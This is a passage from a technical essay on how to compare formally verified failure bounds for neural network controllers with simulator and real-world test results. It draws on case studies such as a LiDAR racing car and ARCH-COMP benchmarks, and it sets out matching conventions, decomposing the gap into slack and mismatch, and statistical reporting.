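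Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, compare whole trajectories instead of single steps. They record how close each run comes to violating its safety requirement, for example the smallest distance between a car and a wall. If the real car's path never differs from the modelled one by more than 20 centimetres under the same disturbances, the real car can hit a wall only in runs where the modelled car comes within 20 centimetres of it. If that happens in 3% of modelled runs, the real failure probability is at most 3%. This bound can be much tighter than one from total variation, because paths that differ by a centimetre at every step count as close. The 20-centimetre figure is hard to establish, and for general systems Cleaveland and colleagues estimate it from trajectories of both the model and the real system.

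*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents a method that does not rely on the gap. It trains candidate policies in simulation but approves one only if data from the environment where it will operate give a low enough upper bound on its expected safety cost. (If a failure costs 1 and everything else costs 0, this is the failure probability.) With a poor simulator, the method needs more real data, but its guarantee is no weaker. The bound stays valid however often the engineer checks it as data arrive.

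The method also allows unlimited policy updates, because the error probabilities of the tests have a finite sum. For example, if the first test has an error probability of 0.5% and each later test has half that of the one before, the total never exceeds 1%, so with 99% confidence no test ever approves an unsafe policy. Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three tasks with deliberately inaccurate simulators.

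A shield can also use an estimated model of the environment. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that can learn the environment's transition probabilities while the controller trains. Its version for large neural models provides guarantees only if the learned model is correctly calibrated, so a mismatch between that model and the environment can invalidate them.

### From a proof to a hallway

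*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) compared formal proofs with physical runs of a small racing car. The car drove through a hallway with right-angle turns and measured its distances to the walls with LiDAR, a laser sensor. A neural network converted the distances into steering.

The researchers trained twelve networks that used 21 rays each. They used Verisig, a tool that calculates every position the car could reach, to try to prove that the car would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds from any start in a 20-centimetre-wide range. The proof succeeded for ten networks and did not finish for two. A successful proof means a failure probability of 0 in this model, although the proof itself involves no probabilities. Verisig could handle about 40 rays at most, while the real sensor had 1,081.

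Each network then drove the real car ten times in the hallway with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, an easier requirement than the 30 centimetres in the proof. Adding up the results gives:

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with a finished proof | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
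| Two without | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

When a smooth surface reflects a ray away, the sensor behaves as if there were no wall in that direction, and the model did not include this fault. Ivanov and colleagues checked the other rays and found more than 90% within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction, so the model was accurate except for the fault that caused most of the crashes. One network whose safety proof was complete crashed in all ten runs with the reflective surfaces uncovered. The 95% confidence interval for its failure probability in that hallway has a lower limit of 69%.

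The paper describes the verification result as strongly correlated with safe performance in the covered hallway. The counts support only the narrower claim that networks with a proof usually drove safely when the hallway resembled the model. The two networks without a proof did just as well there. In the uncovered hallway, the training method made a larger difference. Networks trained with the newer of two algorithms were safe in 50 of 60 runs, compared with 22 of 60 for those trained with the older one.

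Ivanov and colleagues then removed five rays at random near the turn in their simulator. Four networks completed 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of these simulated runs safely. In the uncovered hallway, the same networks had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. Adding this one fault to the simulator reproduced the difference between the fragile and the robust networks. The researchers could not train a network that reliably handled the fault.

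Physical tests from 2026 found smaller gaps. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot reached its goal in 98.3% of simulated runs but only 90.0% of 500 real ones. The safety rate hardly changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. If each real trial counts once, four of the 500 were unsafe, and the 95% interval for the probability of an unsafe trial is 0.2% to 2.0%. The real probability could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the simulated rate to about twice it. The laboratory also had the same layout as the simulation, so the test covered noisy sensors and delayed actions more than unfamiliar surroundings.

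*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) limits its proof to a small safety module whose only inputs are nearby LiDAR distances. A verifier certified 77.1% of the module's possible inputs as safe, and a shield handles the rest. On a real indoor robot, the shield intervened in 7.8% of steps. The paper calls this consistent with the 22.9% of inputs left uncertified, but the share of possible inputs is weak evidence of how often a robot encounters them. The robot reached its goal less often than in simulation. The paper says the safety guarantee still holds if the safety sensors are properly calibrated. The racing car's crashes suggest that calibration alone may not be enough, because a reflective wall can make a correctly calibrated LiDAR register open space.

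## What to match and report before comparing

Ten-step failure figures for the same trained controller have been 7.0%, 8.0%, 14.5%, 15.3% and 56.4%, each correct under its own assumptions. To learn anything from the difference between two such figures, an engineer has to match as many assumptions as possible, measure the effect of the rest, and report both the matched assumptions and the measured effects.

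### One question in writing

The people who run the verifier and the simulator should first write down the quantity they both want, specifying the starting state, the horizon, the definition of failure, the controller semantics, the default action and the environment model. For the vehicle, this could be the probability that a vehicle starting at Centre is Off after any of its first ten steps, if the software always carries out the highest-scoring action, no guard blocks any action, and the road has the probabilities in the original table.

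If a single item changes, the 8.0% figure becomes 16.5% (start at Edge), 7.2% (nine steps), 14.8% (any wheel crossing the boundary is a failure), 15.3% (random draws) or 14.5% (slippery road). With a guard, the figure can be anywhere between 7.0% and 14.8%, depending on the default action. The teams should agree on all six items before either has a result, because people who have already seen a gap may be tempted to pick the convention that closes it.

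Holding everything fixed is difficult even in an organized comparison. ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test or verify physical systems under computer control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for neural network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. Each benchmark specifies equations of motion, a network, a set of starting states, a time limit and a property to prove.

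The tools still verified somewhat different problems. The benchmark controllers choose an action at fixed intervals and hold it in between, in one task for a full second. The tool immrax can't represent this, so it treats the network as reacting continuously. Another tool, CORA, proved that a controller steadies a pole on a cart, but only after each of the four ranges of starting values was cut to 40% of its length, which leaves 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of the original set by volume. The results table marks this entry with an asterisk, which a reader counting only successes could easily miss.

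One benchmark is a version of the collision-avoidance task that Katz and colleagues studied. Its safety property should hold for any acceleration the pilot chooses from a permitted set. Tools that can't follow every choice may assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the two aircraft closer. When the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proves safety under the first assumption and finds a violation under the second. A proof under the second assumption would not strictly cover all the other choices, because a milder acceleration early on can lead the networks to give different advice later.

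The benchmark also changes the definition of failure. Katz and colleagues count a near mid-air collision only when the countdown to horizontal contact reaches zero. The benchmark starts the countdown at 25 seconds, checks ten one-second steps, and counts any altitude difference of 100 feet or less as a violation, although the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from horizontal contact. An encounter could therefore violate the benchmark's property but count as safe in the other study. Units can also affect the results. The benchmark's text describes advisories to climb at "at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound and presumably should be feet per minute. The pilot stops accelerating only once the climb rate complies with the advisory, so a program that used feet per second would keep the aircraft accelerating for the whole run.

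### Three numbers

With the question settled, the engineer needs three numbers:

- B, the verified bound
- m̂, a simulation estimate from the verified model itself
- q̂, a simulation estimate from the full simulator

The gap between the bound and the full simulator then splits into two parts:

B − q̂ = (B − m̂) + (m̂ − q̂)

B and m̂ describe the same model, so the difference between them is slack plus sampling error. The difference between m̂ and q̂ is model mismatch plus the sampling errors of both estimates. Without m̂, readers cannot separate slack from mismatch.

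To get m̂, a program draws each next state from the model's equations or probabilities and runs the real network to choose each action. It should not sample from the verifier's cells, because choosing at random among the actions possible at Edge gives 28.1%, which is the figure for a different controller. If the model leaves other choices open, such as the pilot's acceleration, both simulations need to use the same rule for them. The bound covers every such rule, so B − m̂ then also includes the difference between the results under the chosen rule and the worst one.

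Suppose the verifier uses the coarse Edge cell and the original road, while the full simulator uses the more slippery one. The exact values are:

| Number | Ten-step failure probability from Centre |
|---|---|
| Verified bound | 56.4% |
| Verified model | 8.0% |
| Full simulator | 14.5% |

The bound exceeds the simulator's figure by 42.0 percentage points. Slack adds 48.4 points and the mismatch subtracts 6.4. An engineer who saw only the 56.4% bound and the simulator's 14.5% estimate would see no reason to investigate, because the bound is well above the estimate. But the vehicle drifts twice as often in the simulator as in the model, so the proof does not apply to the simulator's slippery road. The same verification method gives a bound of 82.2% for that road. The simulator's estimate is below 56.4% only because the bound is so loose. A tight bound of 9% would have been below the estimate,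 showing that the model was wrong.

In practice, m̂ and q̂ come from a limited number of runs. With 1,000 runs for each, typical counts would be 80 and 145 failures. The difference of 6.5 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points, so 1,000 runs each are enough to show that the models differ but not to measure the mismatch precisely.

### Finding the cause

A large slack or mismatch is a reason to examine individual runs. When a verifier can't prove a property, it can often return a counterexample, which is a run or a region of states that seems to violate the property. The engineer can replay this in the simulator. In the coarse-cell model, the most probable failing run is a drift to Edge followed by holding and going Off, with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the engineer places the simulated vehicle where it arrives after a drift and runs the network, the network chooses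 "correct". The counterexample results from slack because it depends on an action that the network never takes there.

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, find the most probable failing run in a large chain by giving each transition a length of −log p, where p is its probability. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the run. Their networks produce sequences one item at a time, and one of them plans how to manufacture a part. When that network was trained on very little data, its most probable faulty plan, with a probability of 0.35%, began with a finishing operation before anything had shaped the part. This plan never appears if the software always picks the most likely next item, so a replay would reproduce the error only if it used the same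 rule for choosing items from the network's output.

Some verifiers return regions instead of single runs, and in the highway study Prebet and colleagues started simulations from such regions. Finding every region exactly can be slow. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the inputs for which a collision-avoidance network gives unsafe outputs. A sampling method covered 90.5% of those inputs in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. The sampling method proves nothing about the rest, but it is good enough for choosing where to start replays.

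The engineer can also replay a failed simulator run in the verified model, using the same starting state and disturbances. If the model stays safe, the simulator and the model probably differ in their physics, their definition of failure or the meaning of an action. If the model cannot represent the run, for example because a speed lies outside its permitted range, the proof does not cover that run. CORA uses a similar check. It first simulates random runs to look for violations, then recalculates any failing run with sets that allow for numerical error, because an ordinary simulation isn't a proof.

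Replaying a result to check it requires complete records. In ARCH-COMP's falsification category, tools search for inputs that make a system violate its requirements, and an independent program replays what they submit. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes several replays that did not confirm the reported result. One tool observes a line of five cars only every five seconds, so it can report that a required event never happened when it happened between two observations. Other replays failed because the computers were configured differently.

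In an engine benchmark, the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. One tool, ARIsTEO, kept to this limit, but some of its values were rounded up to exactly 61.2 in the results file, and the checker correctly rejected them as invalid. Engineers should therefore store inputs at full precision, along with the random seed, software version and configuration.

A replay would not reveal the slippery road, because every failing run in that simulator is also possible in the verified model, though less likely there. Comparing single transitions is a better test. If the engineer places the simulated vehicle at Centre 100 times and advances it by one step each time, it drifts about 20 times. The model predicts 10, with a standard deviation of 3. These 100 steps take as much computing as ten complete runs, in which the engineer could expect 1.4 failures instead of the 0.8 predicted by the model.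 That difference is far too small to notice. The single-step test also identifies which transition is wrong.

Some causes, such as a different action rule or a different way of counting stopped runs, do not involve transitions. The engineer can find these by switching one convention at a time and rerunning the simulation.

### Causes that interact

Switching one convention at a time can still mislead, because the effects don't simply add up. Suppose the full simulator has the slippery road and also draws its action at random, choosing "hold" at Edge with probability 0.2. The four combinations are:

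| Drift probability | Highest score | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| 0.2 | 14.5% | 26.7% |

Drawing the action alone adds 7.3 points, and the higher drift probability alone adds 6.4. Together they add 18.7 points, 5.0 more than the sum of their separate effects, because the vehicle reaches Edge more often when it drifts more, and each visit is more dangerous when it sometimes holds there.

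The share attributed to each cause therefore depends on the order of the changes. An engineer who switches the action rule first would attribute 7.3 points to it and 11.4 to the road. Switching the road first would give 6.4 points to the road and 12.3 to the action rule. Both splits are arithmetically correct, so the report should give all four figures.

Differences with opposite effects can also cancel, so two similar failure probabilities are weak evidence that the components behind them match. If the simulator's drift probability were 0.05 instead of 0.2, random draws would give a failure probability of 8.2%. This is close to the model's 8.0%, even though the simulator and the model differ in how they represent both the road and the controller.

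Six conventions with two possible values each give 64 combinations. Instead of simulating them all, an engineer can switch each convention alone in the verified model, then switch each one back alone in the full simulator. Including the two unchanged versions, this takes 14 simulations. If a convention has very different effects in the two settings, it interacts with something else, and the engineer can test it in pairs with the other conventions.

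Small effects require many runs. To distinguish two failure probabilities p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level with 80% power, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference. The formula gives about 11,000 runs of each version for comparing a guard whose blocks count as safe (7.0%) with one that falls back to "correct" (8.0%). With that many runs, the difference would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points.

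Good logs can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. The engineer can let every blocked run continue with "correct" and record when the first block occurs. The same runs then provide both figures, and the difference between them is the share of runs that fail after a block. About ten of 1,000 runs will do so, which gives a 95% interval of 0.5% to 1.8%, almost as precise as the estimate from 22,000 separate runs. For conventions that change the motion itself, using the same random numbers in both versions can help similarly.

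### When the model comes from data

If engineers estimate a model from data, its verified bound depends on the sample, so the report has to include a confidence level. How this level combines with the failure probability depends on what the confidence level refers to.

Suppose engineers observed 100 drifts in 1,000 steps from Centre and 100 failures in 1,000 corrections at Edge. For each rate, the upper Clopper–Pearson limit at 97.5% confidence is 12.0%. The chance that at least one limit is too low is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. With both rates at their limits, the ten-step failure probability is 11.3%, so the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the true probability is no higher. According to the estimated model, the vehicle would meet a 10% requirement, but these data are not enough to establish that it does.

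The remaining 5% is the chance that the sample was misleading, not a share of runs that fail, so it should not be added to the 11.3%. But when a claim relies on several estimates, their allowed chances of being wrong do add up. Three estimates with 95% confidence each would guarantee only 85% confidence in the whole claim.

*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) reports a different kind of percentage, for controllers that steer from camera images. These networks are too large for closed-loop verifiers, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate the large one from the exact state instead of images. They computed the sets of all positions the system could reach under the small networks. They then simulated both kinds of controller from the same random starts and recorded the largest distance between each pair of paths. For each region of starts, they ran 60 pairs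 and widened the computed sets by the 58th smallest distance. This method is conformal prediction, which the taxiing shield also used for its sets of possible states. A path from a new random start in that region has at least a 95% chance of staying within the widened sets.

Here the remaining 5% is a share of runs that may escape the proof, so it belongs in the failure probability. If the proof shows that the widened sets are entirely safe, the failure probability is at most 5%. In general, let b be the failure bound from the proof, α the share of runs that may escape it, and δ the total error permitted for the estimates. Then, with confidence of at least 1 − δ,

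failure probability ≤ b + α

For example, if the vehicle's sensors met the model's assumptions throughout at least 99% of runs, the 11.3% would rise to 12.3%, still with 95% confidence.

Geng and colleagues state their theorem more strongly than their sampling supports, as if the widened sets contained the paths from every start at once with 95% probability. This is too strong because the two largest of the 60 distances normally exceed the margin. The 95% is also an average over possible samples of 60. In any one region, there is about a 5% chance that the margin covers fewer than 90% of starts. The pendulum had 64 regions, so about three could fall below 90%.

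The researchers compared their verdicts with simulations of a pendulum, a car on a hill and a cart with a pole. They divided the starting states into small cells and called a cell truly safe if all ten random runs from it succeeded. With several small networks per system, between 97.9% and 100% of the cells they verified as safe passed this test, above the required 95%. They verified 72% to 79% of the cells that passed. The test is fairly weak, since a cell where 5% of starts fail would pass it 60% of the time. To guarantee an escape share of at most 0.1% in this way, they would need at least 999 pairs of runs for each region instead of 60.

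### A table to publish

A complete report on the vehicle could look like this:

| Item | Verified bound | Verified model | Full simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Centre | Centre | Centre |
| Horizon | 10 steps, including the state after the last | same | same |
| Failure | Off at the end of a step | same | same |
| Controller semantics | any action possible in the cell | highest score | highest score |
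| Default action | none needed, no guard | same | same |
| Environment: drift at Centre | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.2** |
| Environment: failed correction at Edge | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Method | recursion over cells | exact recursion | exact recursion |
| Result | at most 56.4% | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| 95% interval if 1,000 runs gave the expected count | – | 6.4% to 9.9% | 12.4% to 16.8% |
| Difference from the column to the left | – | 48.4 points of slack | 6.4 points of mismatch |

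The bold entry is the only unintended difference. The verified bound also allows more actions than the controller takes, but this overapproximation is deliberate and appears as slack. For a model estimated from data, the table should also list b, α and δ in separate rows.

A report of an inexact result should state whether it is a lower or an upper bound. Spieker and colleagues build chains that leave out very unlikely continuations, and they publish the omitted probability beside each result. For their best-trained planning network, the probability of a complete, well-formed plan is between 97.4% and 100%, and the 2.6-point gap is the probability of the omitted continuations. They warn that the same calculation gives only a lower bound on the probability of an error. The omitted continuations may include faulty plans even if the chain contains none, so an upper bound requires adding the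 omitted probability.

Published comparisons usually contain much less. CORA's results table in the 2026 competition lists a verdict and a computing time for each task. It places a "less robust" double-pendulum controller with an unknown result next to a "more robust" one that violates its specification. But the more robust one had to stay within narrower limits, over a shorter time, so the verdicts do not show which is safer. The table of methods in Marzari and colleagues' survey has columns for the horizon, the type of network and the strength of the guarantee, but none for the environment model or the default action. They also note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks and that most methods assume the dynamics are known or well approximated.

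In the falsification category, the main result is the falsification rate, the number of searches out of ten that found a failing input. It measures how well the search tool works, not the probability of failure. In one benchmark, a car's speed must stay below 120 for 20 seconds. Random inputs produced no violation in ten searches of up to 1,500 simulations each, while a search guided by reinforcement learning found one in all ten, after about 31 simulations on average. Khandait and colleagues require every team to submit the failing inputs so that others can check them. Reports that contain only a failure rate would benefit from the same rule.

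### The cost of matching

Matching can take a lot of computing, mainly in the full simulator. Simulating the verified model usually takes the least, since that model is simpler. Fourteen versions with 11,000 runs each would make 154,000 runs in the full simulator, which would take 107 days on one machine at a minute per run, as in the car-racing study. Engineers can avoid most of these runs by trying the action rules and default actions in the verified model first, then repeating in the full simulator only those that had a large effect. This could miss a convention that matters only in combination with something the verified model lacks, such as sliding tyres.

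The other objection is that a simulator made to match the model loses the realism that justified building it. Competitions have accepted some of this loss. According to *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report Stochastic Models* (2023), the organizers of ARCH-COMP's category for probabilistic models set out to collect minimal benchmarks that every tool could run. Two years later, *Stochastic Models* (2025) introduced simplified benchmarks for tools that were "previously not directly comparable". Simplified benchmarks are a sensible way to compare tools, but results on them are weak evidence about detailed systems.

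With the three numbers, we can judge a controller without removing tyres, gusts and glare from the full simulator, because the simulation of the verified model connects it to the proof. Only the starting conditions, the horizon, the definition of failure, the controller semantics and the default action have to match. If they differ, it is usually better to use the version closer to the real machine, even if that means changing the model and repeating the proof.

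Sometimes a difference can't be removed, for example when a commercial simulator ends every blocked run, so there is no way to see what would have happened next. The report should then give both limits, one counting every blocked run as safe and the other counting them all as failures.
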